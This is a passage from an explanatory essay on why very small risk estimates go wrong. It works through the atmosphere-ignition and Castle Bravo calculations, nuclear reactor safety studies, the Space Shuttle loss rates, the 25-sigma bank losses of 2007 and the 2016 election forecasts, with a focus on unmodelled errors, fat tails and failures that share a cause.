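Bethe was right about the physics, but "impossible" describes the in-model probability. Suppose a physicist in July 1945 thought there was a 1% chance that the argument was flawed. To stay within Compton's limit, he would have to believe that the chance of igniting the air if the argument was flawed was at most three in 10,000. That belief was defensible, since most flaws would have been harmless and the comparison with stars gave a second reason for confidence. But it was a judgment about unknown errors and could not be derived from the energy-balance calculation.

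### A yield of 15 megatons

The United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Shrimp at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers had predicted 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The actual yield was 15 megatons, almost twice the top of the range.

About 10 of the 15 megatons came from fission in the natural uranium around the fusion fuel, and fission leaves radioactive debris. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the fallout area at 7,000 square miles (about 18,000 square kilometres). The fallout exposed nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radiation. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

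The usual explanation for the error is that the designers overlooked a reaction in the fuel. Shrimp used lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. Up to 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces helium and tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The designers had counted on this reaction. In the usual account, they expected almost nothing from lithium-7, but a fast neutron can break that up too:

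⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

A neutron with an energy of about 3 MeV or more can split lithium-7 into helium, tritium and a slower neutron, which can then make more tritium from lithium-6. Lithium-7 is stable and breaks up only because a neutron strikes it, although Ord and colleagues loosely call this a decay. Fusion of deuterium with tritium releases 14 MeV neutrons, and at that energy lithium-7 is about ten times as likely as lithium-6 to produce tritium.

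The designers knew very little about this reaction. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) describes a paper that appeared on the day of the test and gave an early estimate of how readily the reaction occurs. The estimate covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen and was about a seventh of the modern value. By July, Los Alamos had a figure close to the modern one.

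But Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, say the usual explanation is false. When they ran the laboratory's modern computer codes on the Bravo design, they found that lithium-7 had contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's codes. The real cause may have been an error in the equations of state, which describe how a material's pressure depends on its density and temperature. Bates and Chadwick offer this only as speculation and think the true reason may never be known, because few records survive.

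Their published paper doesn't give the amount of energy lithium-7 supplied, so outsiders can't check the calculation. Still, agreement between two weapons laboratories is better evidence than a story that fits the facts. The old story was persuasive because the designers had known little about lithium-7 and the yield was higher than predicted, but those facts don't show that the first caused the second.

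### What a safety margin covers

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to show that losses exceed gains, so they could make every uncertain number worse than they believed it to be. If the losses still exceeded the gains, moderate errors in those numbers wouldn't change the conclusion. The Bravo designers were trying to predict the yield, and it was less obvious which errors were safe. Assuming a low yield is cautious if the worry is a dud, but protecting people downwind requires assuming a high one.

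Converting a safety factor into a probability requires an estimate of how large the errors might be. Suppose the physicists' ratio of losses to gains was usually right to within a factor of two, with errors following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If they calculated a ratio of 1.6, there would be about a 25% chance that the true ratio was below one and the reaction could spread. (The real chance was much lower, because they had deliberately chosen numbers that made the ratio too low.) If they calculated a ratio of 1,000, the chance would be about one in 10^23, though this is only an in-model probability.

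It assumes, among other things, that the physicists hadn't missed a source of energy. Call the known gains G and the losses L, so that the safety factor is s = L/G. An overlooked reaction that adds energy at a rate G′ makes ignition possible only if G + G′ is greater than L, which means that

G′ > (s − 1) × G

To eliminate a safety factor of 1.6, an overlooked reaction would have to supply at least 60% as much energy as all the known ones combined, and for a factor of 1,000 it would have to supply at least 999 times as much. A wide margin therefore gives some protection against omissions as well as wrong numbers, but we can't tell from it whether a reaction is missing or how much energy that reaction would supply.

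The 1946 analysis missed a reaction. Wiescher and Langanke point out that neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. Bomb tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere by the 1960s. The reaction posed no risk of ignition, because it uses up a neutron without releasing another and so can't sustain itself.

The Bravo designers had much less room for error, because the top of their range was only a third above their best guess. If the old explanation had been right, doubling or halving every number they had for lithium-6 would still have taught them nothing about lithium-7.

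### One failure out of two

These two cases are too few to show how often physicists get calculations of this kind wrong. One failure in two trials is compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with any failure rate from about 1% to 99%. The cases are also famous ones rather than a random sample, as were the well-known wrong dismissals of flight and nuclear power. A fatal error in the atmosphere calculation could not have appeared in the sample, because nobody would have survived to record it.

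The cases also differ in what counts as a failure. The Bravo prediction was wrong by a factor of 2.5. If the 1946 physicists had underestimated the fusion energy by that much at 10 MeV, the safety factor of 1.6 would not have covered the error. At the temperatures that real bombs produce in air, the same error would not have mattered.

Bravo shows that skilled physicists can make serious errors even when they have every reason to get the answer right. Even if this was the only such failure in a thousand comparable predictions, it would be hard to justify giving a new calculation of this type only a one-in-a-million chance of a serious flaw, especially if nobody had measured its main inputs. Bravo gives little help in judging how dangerous a flaw would be, since physicists still don't know what went wrong.

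## Reactor meltdowns and the Space Shuttle

In 1972 the American government began a study of how often a nuclear reactor would melt down. No commercial reactor of the usual American types had done so, but those reactors had run for too few years to show that meltdowns were rare. The study's engineers therefore looked at smaller failures that happen often enough to count, such as pumps that don't start and valves that stick. They then calculated how often these failures would combine to melt the fuel.

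Fifteen years earlier, the Atomic Energy Commission had simply polled experts on the probability of an accident that could kill 3,400 people: a sudden loss of cooling water in which the emergency cooling and the containment building also failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the poll suggested a probability of about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

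### From stuck valves to a meltdown

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the fragments of split uranium atoms are radioactive and continue to decay. The fuel melts if nothing removes this heat. Reactors therefore have several cooling systems, and a meltdown normally requires a series of failures.

Engineers trace a series of failures with an *event tree*. They start from one failure, such as a burst pipe, and work forwards, branching at each safety system according to whether it works. If a large pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 times it is needed, that path leads to a meltdown once in 100,000 reactor-years.

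The one in 100 comes from a *fault tree*, which works backwards from a system's failure to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. If either of two faults could cause the failure alone, engineers add their probabilities, which is a good approximation when both are small. If the failure requires both faults, engineers multiply the probabilities, provided the faults are independent. They repeat this until they reach parts such as valves and switches, for which they have failure records.

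The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published as WASH-1400, puts the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one in 200 a year for the 100 reactors that the country expected to have by 1980. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, and his team examined thousands of accident paths.

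The team got much smaller probabilities by also multiplying by the chances of a large radioactive leak, unfavourable weather and many people nearby. They estimated the chance of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at one in 100 million per reactor-year, which implies that only one meltdown in 5,000 would be that bad. They estimated that a person living in the general vicinity of a reactor had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

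A lottery jackpot's odds are also a product of larger probabilities, but the rules of the game determine what can happen and how those probabilities combine. Rasmussen's team had to list the possible accidents themselves and judge which failures were independent. They admitted that they couldn't prove the list was complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed anything that would significantly change the risk.

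Reactors of these types had operated for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, so by the rule of three the rate could have been as high as one in 67 per reactor-year. The estimate was 300 times lower, and the evidence for the lower rate had to come from the fault trees.

### Failures that share a cause

Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool it, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands. But perhaps a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops both, such as a flooded room or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. It happens once in 10,000 demands, and the remaining failures hardly add to it:

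P(both fail) = 0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001

The pair is about a hundred times less reliable than the independent calculation suggests. Adding a third pump would lower the independent figure to one in a billion, but if the shared causes also stop that pump, the real figure stays at about one in 10,000. To bring two pumps down to even two in a million, engineers would have to make sure that no more than one failure in a thousand was shared. (Forecasters who rely on the same mistaken assumption can fail together in much the same way.)

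In March 1975, seven months before the NRC published the study, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was checking for air leaks with a candle and set fire to insulation around electrical cables. The fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because the builders had broken the rules for keeping the systems' cables apart. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven valves that kept the pressure down. The only pump still supplying water was too small to supply enough in the long run, but workers repaired the valves in time.

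Rasmussen's team later calculated that such a fire had a one in 300 chance of leading to a meltdown. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), attacked the study so vigorously that the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, explain that Rasmussen's team treated the failure time of the last four valves as random, with an average of five and a half hours. This gave a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner, when the reactor was hotter. In fact, all four valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, which had run out. By the same reasoning, the reviewers note, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

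Rasmussen's team had a harder problem with control rods, which slide into a reactor to stop the chain reaction. They needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and had little data on shared failures. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the chance for all three is one in a trillion. If all three fail on 1% of the occasions when one does, it is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two figures:

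√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average of the same two figures is about one in two million, 500 times higher than the team's result. The team had no evidence for preferring either kind of average. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," Lewis and colleagues write. They would have preferred a range to a single number.

They also had newer evidence about reactor shutdown systems. The shutdown system at an American-designed reactor in Germany had failed during a test, which was one failure in 659 reactor-years. Assuming that monthly tests would leave such a fault undiscovered for two weeks on average, the chance of the system failing when needed was about six in 100,000, four or five times the study's estimate.

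### The Lewis report and Three Mile Island

Lewis and his colleagues endorsed the trees as a method and thought the NRC should use them more. They were certain that the study's stated uncertainty, a factor of five either way, was too small. But they couldn't say whether the study's estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low, because they had found errors in both directions.

Some of the study's choices made reactors look too dangerous. The team often used the cautious values that regulators favour, and they gave operators little credit for improvising, even though improvisation had saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. Other choices made reactors look too safe. The team dismissed fires and earthquakes as minor risks on evidence that the reviewers found unconvincing. They also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others, many of which lacked an automatic device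 that cut the risk of one type of meltdown by a factor of ten.

An estimate of one in 20,000 could plausibly be too high, whereas almost every plausible correction to one in a billion would be upward. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, by the consulting firm Science Applications, Inc., argues that the study's figures were most likely 12 times too high, though it agrees that the error ranges were far too narrow.

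Some reviewers had a "nagging uncertainty" that a new type of accident would turn up, while others thought that unknown accidents would at most multiply the risk by a small factor. Frank von Hippel, a physicist in the group, doubted that anyone could use fault trees to show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could establish. That is the main point in dispute, because fault trees are most useful when the operating record is too short to estimate the risk from.

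In January 1979 the NRC accepted the main criticisms. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. According to the NRC's own history, the summary had presented the low probabilities with more confidence than the underlying work justified.

Two months later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted down. The pumps that normally supplied water to its steam generators stopped, and a relief valve opened and then failed to close. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped.

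Rasmussen's team had identified all three elements of this accident (an interruption to normal operation, a small leak of coolant and human error) as important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and his colleagues had complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to these risks. The trees had helped to find the weak points even though nobody could trust the total probability. American reactors had by then operated for roughly 400 reactor-years, and at a rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a meltdown in that time was only about 2%.

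### The record after Fukushima

By the end of 2011, power reactors around the world had operated for about 14,500 reactor-years. One core had melted at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. The observed rate depends on how people count:

| What is counted | Meltdowns | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
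|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every melted core | 5 | 14,500 | 1 in 2,900 | 0.1% |
| Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 14,500 | 1 in 4,800 | 4% |
| American reactors only | 1 | about 3,600 | 1 in 3,600 | 16% |

The 0.1% is misleading because it holds only if the five meltdowns were independent. A single tsunami flooded the backup power at Fukushima, so the three meltdowns there had a common cause. The second row is a fairer test of the estimate, though counting Fukushima once would understate how many cores are likely to melt.

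Many engineers object to pooling such different reactors. Chernobyl's reactor had a Soviet design that could become unstable at low power, and it lacked a Western-style containment building. Rasmussen's team never claimed that its study described that reactor. Fukushima is harder to exclude, since its reactors had an American design and closely resembled one of the two reactors that the team had studied. But they stood on a coast exposed to tsunamis, behind a sea wall that was too low. Designs and training also improved after 1979, so an average over fifty years may overstate the risk from a modern reactor.

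These are good reasons not to treat one in 2,900 as the risk at any particular plant. But restricting the record to similar reactors leaves very little evidence. One meltdown in 3,600 reactor-years is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any rate from about one in 140,000 to one in 650, so the American record doesn't refute Rasmussen's estimate or do much to support it. The objection also applies to Rasmussen's study, because if reactors differ too much for their accidents to be pooled, engineers can't safely apply an analysis of two reactors to a hundred.

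### Parameters, models and completeness

The NRC now requires more care with uncertainty. NUREG-1855, its guidance revised in 2017, separates uncertainty into three types, which are parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

Analysts give each parameter, such as a pump's failure rate, a range of values and repeat the calculation many times with values from those ranges. They must use the same value for identical pumps, because those pumps share the same unknown rate. If that rate is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or 19 in 10,000, it averages one in 1,000. The chance that both pumps fail is the average of the two squares, or 1.8 in a million, even if no common cause connects them. This is nearly double the one in a million that the average rate alone would give, but leaving out common-cause failures in the earlier example changed the answer by a factor of a hundred.

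To deal with model uncertainty, such as doubt about how the seals on a coolant pump leak when they overheat, analysts identify the assumptions that matter, replace them with plausible alternatives, and check whether the result still meets the regulator's limit. They can also average over the alternatives. Lewis and his colleagues give the formula as

P = Σ P(M) Q(M)

where P(M) is the failure probability according to model M and Q(M) is the probability that M is right. This is the formula for a fallible argument with any number of models in place of "sound" and "not sound". It holds only if exactly one of the models is right, and in practice nobody can write down all the candidates.

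*Completeness uncertainty* is uncertainty about causes that the analysis leaves out. If analysts know they have left out fires, for example, they can calculate a deliberately pessimistic upper limit on the risk from fires and see whether it would change the decision. They can't do this for causes that nobody has thought of, which are the engineer's version of the catch-all. Designers guard against those with safety margins and several layers of protection, hoping that at least one layer will work whatever the cause.

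The list of known causes did grow. When the NRC re-examined five plants for NUREG-1150, published in 1990, its analysts included failures of coolant-pump seals and links between systems that engineers had understood less well in 1975. The analysts had also found new ways to recover from an accident. They advised caution with any estimated frequency of core damage below one in 100,000 per reactor-year, because the analysis might not cover every relevant event.

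Risk studies leave out some failures deliberately. Rasmussen's team concluded that the steel vessel around the core was so unlikely to burst that it added nothing to the overall risk. Lewis and his colleagues singled out this judgment as one made without any direct experience, the kind most likely to be badly wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists later complained that risk studies still treated these vessels as fail-proof, although brittle steel had forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to close.

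### The missing branches of a fault tree

In *Fault trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, the psychologists who ran the experiments on feeling certain, tested how well people notice that a list of causes is incomplete. They showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems".

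People who saw the full tree assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had assigned 39% to those branches, so the second group should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems", but they assigned 14%. A third group saw a tree without the branches for the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, and assigned 23% when they should have assigned 61%. Experienced car mechanics also failed to allow for most of what was missing.

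Forgetfulness may not be the whole explanation. Some people may have counted a flat battery under "starting system" when they couldn't find a branch for it. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued in 2005 that people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see, and then adjust too little. If so, a list with fewer branches would mislead even someone who remembered all the causes. Either way, feeling that little is missing from a tree is poor evidence that it is complete.

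Reactor engineers work in teams for years and study past accidents, so they should do better than people in a brief experiment. If they still overlook accidents as likely as all the known ones together, an estimated risk of one in 20,000 only rises to one in 10,000. Overlooking the same one in 20,000 risk would make an estimate of one in a billion about 50,000 times too low.

### One in 100,000 for the Space Shuttle

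NASA's Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. It was the 25th flight of the Shuttle program. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

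The managers justified their figure by engineering judgment and the extra care NASA takes when people are on board. They hadn't calculated it from a fault tree. A safety officer at the launch range had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets, or about one in 24. He thought careful selection of parts might get the rate below one in 100, but that one in 1,000 was probably not achievable.

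Feynman also objected to how NASA used a safety margin. *Challenger* was lost because rubber rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through. Tests had shown that a ring would still seal unless the damage went three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers hadn't meant the rings to erode at all. Feynman compared the claim to calling a bridge safe because a beam had cracked only a third of the way through. NASA's margin compared the damage so far with the damage that would be fatal, though nobody understood what controlled the damage. The safety factor in the 1946 report on igniting the air, by contrast, was based on deliberately pessimistic numbers.

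The 24 successful flights before *Challenger* provided almost no evidence about who was right. By the rule of three, they were compatible with a risk as high as 12% per flight. The chance that all 24 would succeed was 79% if the engineers were right and nearly 100% if the managers were, so the record favours the managers by only about 1.3 to one.

The 25th flight changed that. If the risk per flight is p, the chance of exactly one loss in 25 flights is

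25 × p × (1 − p)²⁴

This is about 0.196 when p is one in 100, and about 0.00025 when p is one in 100,000. The record up to and including *Challenger* therefore favours the engineers' figure by nearly 800 to one.

Suppose that before the first launch an observer was 99% confident in the managers' figure and gave the engineers' figure the remaining 1%. That 1% should have raised her overall probability of losing a given flight to about one in 9,000, which is 11 times the managers' figure. After *Challenger*, her odds should have shifted from 99 to one in favour of the managers' figure to about eight to one in favour of the engineers', making her about 89% sure that the risk was one in 100.

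This calculation assumes that one of the two figures is correct. One in 25 fits the first 25 flights about twice as well as one in 100 does, so including it would raise the estimated risk. The managers' figure fits the record hundreds of times worse than either one in 25 or one in 100, so the case against it doesn't depend on leaving one in 25 out.

NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had knocked a hole in the wing during launch, and hot gas entered through it when the Shuttle returned to the atmosphere. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept it, as it had the damaged rings. The Shuttle made 135 flights before it retired in 2011, so the observed rate of loss was one in 68. Two losses in 135 flights are about 260,000 times more likely if the chance of loss per flight is one in 100 than if it is one in 100,000.

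NASA's analysts eventually built a detailed risk model and applied it retrospectively to the whole programme. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), by Teri Hamlin and colleagues, puts the risk of losing a shuttle at about one in ten per flight early on, falling to about one in 90 by the end as engineers found and fixed problems. The early figure may be somewhat high, since it implies only an 8% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss, as the shuttle did. But if it is even roughly right, the engineers who said one in 100 had also been far too optimistic about the flights up to *Challenger*.

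## The bank losses of August 2007 and the 2016 US election

The reactor engineers arrived at tiny probabilities by multiplying many larger ones. An analyst can get a far smaller number more quickly by assuming that losses or errors follow a certain curve, usually the symmetrical bell shape of the *normal curve*, and calculating how little of the curve lies beyond some extreme value. Nobody has data that far out, so the answer depends almost entirely on the curve the analyst chose.

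### Losses of 25 standard deviations

In the second week of August 2007, hedge funds that picked shares by computer suffered unprecedented losses. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites a newspaper report that Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost more than 30% of its value in a week. David Viniar, the bank's finance chief, said his staff were seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

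The standard deviation, or sigma, measures how much a quantity usually varies. If daily losses follow a normal curve, a loss of two sigma or more happens on about one trading day in 44. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated the probability of a loss of 25 sigma or more as about 3 × 10^-138 on any one day. With 250 trading days a year, that is one such day every 1.3 × 10^135 years. They compare the probability to that of winning a lottery with odds of one in 2.5 million 21 or 22 times in a row.

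This paper is very probably the source of the "one in 10^135" that Alexander, on his blog Slate Star Codex, says bankers gave as the yearly chance that their trading strategy would fail. Viniar described the size of the moves but gave no probability. Four academics later assumed a normal curve and converted his remark into an average wait of 10^135 years, which is the same as a yearly chance of one in 10^135. The figure wasn't a forecast, and it applies to a single 25-sigma day, though Viniar had spoken of several.

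### The same loss under a fatter curve

Market losses have a *fat tail*, which means that extreme values are far more likely than under a normal curve. Statisticians often describe them with the Student t curve, whose tails get fatter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom gets smaller. With three degrees of freedom, and scaled to have the same standard deviation as the normal curve, the probability of a loss of k sigma or more is

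P = 1/2 − (1/π) × [arctan(k) + k/(1 + k²)]

For large k this is close to 0.21/k³, so doubling the size of a loss makes it only about eight times rarer. (Some curves have such fat tails that the expected loss is infinite, but this one doesn't.)

| Size of loss | Chance per day, normal curve | Chance per day, Student t curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma or more | 1 in 44 | 1 in 49 |
| 3 sigma or more | 1 in 741 | 1 in 144 |
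| 5 sigma or more | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 620 |
| 10 sigma or more | 1 in 1.3 × 10^23 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 25 sigma or more | 1 in 3 × 10^137 | 1 in 74,000 |

A trader who counted two-sigma days would see five or six a year under either curve. Ten years of three-sigma days would usually be enough to tell the curves apart, since the normal curve predicts about three and the fat-tailed curve about 17. At 25 sigma, the trader would have no days to count, and the probability also depends on the exact shape of the fat tail. Using four degrees of freedom instead of three changes it from one in 74,000 to about one in 520,000.

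Dowd and colleagues anticipate the objection about fat tails and dismiss it in a footnote, saying that even if the true probability were 10^100 times higher, it would make no practical difference. That is correct for a factor of 10^100, but the Student t curve raises the probability by a factor of more than 10^132, to one in 74,000. At that probability, a fund would have one such day in about 300 years, and among a hundred independent funds, one would have such a day about every three years.

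A risk manager doesn't need to believe in the fat tail to be affected by it. Suppose she is 99% sure of the normal curve and gives the Student t curve the remaining 1%. Her overall probability of a 25-sigma day is

P = 0.99 × (3 × 10⁻¹³⁸) + 0.01 × (1.36 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 1.36 × 10⁻⁷

or about one in 7.4 million. The curve she is 99% sure of supplies only about two parts in 10^131 of that total. If she gave the Student t curve a one-in-a-billion chance instead, it would still supply practically all of her overall probability, which would be about one in 74 trillion.

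One in 7.4 million means one such day in about 30,000 years. Some commentators said at the time that a 25-sigma event should happen once in 100,000 years, and Dowd and colleagues tease them for being out by 130 decimal places. The commentators' figure was absurd as a reading of the normal curve, but as an overall probability it was far more sensible than the figure correctly calculated from that curve.

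If the risk manager did see such a day, she should abandon the normal curve. Nassim Taleb makes this argument in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners excused the loss by calling it a "10 sigma" event. Taleb asks whether the event was really that rare or their model was wrong. If the partners had begun 99% sure of the normal curve, with the Student t curve as the only alternative, one ten-sigma day should have cut their confidence in the normal curve to about four in 10^18.

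### Calm years and crowded trades

The sigma could also be wrong, whichever of the two curves is used. In *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, a speech he gave as a Bank of England official, Haldane (2009) blames models built on data from the unusually calm decade before the crisis. Measured by that decade's sigma, the three worst months on record for British share prices, two in 1720 and one in 1987, would have been losses of 12.7, 6.9 and 6.5 sigma. If Goldman's sigma was five times too small, its 25-sigma days were five-sigma days, and even the normal curve gives those a chance of one in 3.5 million.

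Haldane also estimates that a firm relying on data from the calm decade would have underpriced insurance against falling share prices by about 45% if the policy covered any fall from the current level, and by nearly 90% if it covered only falls of more than half. Incentives, as well as honest error, may explain some of this optimism. At a meeting before the crisis, a banker told officials that nobody had any incentive to run severe stress tests, because in a shock that bad the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway.

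Something must have connected the losses that came "several days in a row", because neither a fat tail nor a larger sigma explains why they came together. Under the Student t curve, the chance of 25-sigma losses on three given consecutive days is about one in 4 × 10^14 if the days are independent.

Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to sell quickly on 7 and 8 August, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Many funds had used similar methods and so held similar shares, often with borrowed money. The sales moved prices against every fund with the same holdings, and some of those funds then sold to reduce their risk, which moved prices further. Prices partly recovered on 10 August, as one would expect if forced selling had moved them. Khandani and Lo stress that their evidence is indirect, but Goldman Sachs (2007) also blamed overlapping trades and rising correlations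 in its statement on the losses.

More data might not have revealed this danger. Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same kind, which buys yesterday's losing shares and bets against yesterday's winners. It lost heavily in August 2007 but had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, during the crisis that ruined Long-Term Capital Management. Far more money had gone into such strategies since then. Even a fat-tailed curve fitted to the older returns would have described a much less crowded market.

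### 99% and 71% for Hillary Clinton

Forecasters used opinion polls to estimate Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the US presidential election of November 2016, which she lost to Donald Trump. Their estimates ranged from 71% to over 99%, according to a review by Kennedy, Saad and colleagues (2018). The lowest came from Nate Silver's website FiveThirtyEight, and one of the highest came from the Princeton Election Consortium, a site run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang.

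The two sites used much the same polls and had Clinton ahead by similar margins. Wang (2016), in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, explains how he turned a margin into a probability. He first calculated the uniform shift towards Trump in every state's polls that would make the election a toss-up. Two days before the vote, that shift was 2.6 percentage points. He then needed the probability that the polls overstated Clinton's margin by more than that.

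For the polling error he chose a Student t curve with three degrees of freedom, the same fat-tailed shape as in the example of the risk manager. He set the typical size of the error by judgment, at less than one point. With his curve and his margin, the choice of that one number has the following effect:

| Assumed typical polling error | Clinton's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99.3% |
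| 0.8 points | 97.6% |
| 1.1 points | 95% |
| 4 points | 72% |
| 5 points | 68% |

Wang had allowed for a fat tail, but his curve was too narrow for it to help much. He had some evidence that the error would be small, since by his measure the polls had missed by only about 0.6 points over the previous six presidential elections. But after six elections without a large miss, the chance of one in any given election could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

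Other evidence was available before the vote. Political Wire (2016) quotes Harry Enten of FiveThirtyEight pointing out four days before the election that the national polls had missed by 2.7 points in 2012, and that Clinton led by only 3.3. Silver called 98% or 99% "not defensible based on the empirical evidence" in a tweet that Progress Pond (2016) reproduces. (He had been much too confident himself in 2015, when he dismissed Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination.)

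Wang accepted before the vote that 1.1 points was a more reasonable error, but refused to change his model so late. The site kept showing more than 99%, according to *Unskewing the Election*. Retellings usually leave out his final estimate. On election morning, Wang (2016) gave 93% in *Final Projections 2016*, using the larger error and a margin that had shrunk to 2.2 points.

### Errors that polls share

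Clinton needed Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, where she was ahead in the polls. Suppose Trump had a 20% chance in each. If the polling errors in the three states were independent, he would win all three with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If one shared error decided all three, the probability would be 20%.

The truth lies somewhere between. Say that in one election out of five the polls everywhere understate Trump, which gives him an 80% chance in each state, and that otherwise he has a 5% chance in each. His chance in any single state is still 20%, but his chance of winning all three is now about 10%:

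0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.10

That is nearly 13 times the independent figure. The actual forecasts were close to this example. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and Chance's *Epic Fail?* reports that on election morning FiveThirtyEight gave him a 21.1% chance in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin. Multiplying these chances, which assumes the states are independent, also gives a 0.8% chance of winning all three. Full correlation would give 16.5%, the chance in the least likely state.

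Averaging many polls doesn't remove an error they all share, as Quanta Magazine (2016) explains. Suppose each poll has an independent error of about 3.5 points and a shared error of about 2 points. Averaging 100 polls reduces the independent error to about 0.35 points but leaves the shared error at about 2. The shared error is like a common-cause failure in a reactor.

Pollsters can share an error because some kinds of voters are hard for all of them to reach. Undecided voters are another source of shared error, because polls can't record decisions that people haven't made yet. According to FiveThirtyEight, about 12% of voters in the final national polls of 2016 were undecided or backed minor candidates, compared with 3% in 2012. If such voters split three to two for one candidate, that candidate's margin grows by 2.4 points when they are 12% of the electorate and by 0.6 points when they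 are 3%.

An error shared by all the polls distorts a very confident forecast the most. Nautilus' *The Devil in the Polling Data* compares two mock models of a state like Michigan, one giving Clinton a 70% chance of winning and the other 99%. If all the polls overstate her lead by three points, Trump's chance rises from 30% to 47% in the first model and from 1% to 37% in the second.

### The modellers' explanations

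Wang blamed himself as well as the polls. In the comments under Princeton Election Consortium's *Politics & Polls #20*, he put the error across all polls at 4% and called his own allowance for it "excessively aggressive". In December he wrote on the site that he had made the mistake when he set up the model in July, because the number had seemed minor then. He decided to report margins in future instead of probabilities. "Two points ahead, give or take two points" would have shown readers how close the race was, but anyone who wanted to know how likely Trump was to win would still have had to assume a probability distribution for the polling error.

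On election night, the statistician Andrew Gelman and his colleague Pierre-Antoine Kremp updated their forecast and gave Clinton a nearly 100% chance of winning. In *Election forecasting updating error*, Gelman (2016) explains that they combined the polls with early-voting tallies. They assumed that errors in the tallies were independent between states, and may not have allowed for enough correlation in the polls' errors. The agreement between the two kinds of evidence gave them "a false feeling of near-certainty".

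Drew Linzer, who had given Trump a 12% chance of winning, found that Trump beat the polling averages by five points in the average state. In Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?*, he tests whether a few bad pollsters were responsible by removing the two largest, which had supplied 29% of his polls. The forecast hardly changed, as one would expect if the pollsters shared the error. Linzer argues that no reasonable model based on polls could have predicted a Trump victory. In his view, FiveThirtyEight came closer because it trusted the polls less, and would have been just as uncertain if the error had gone the other way.

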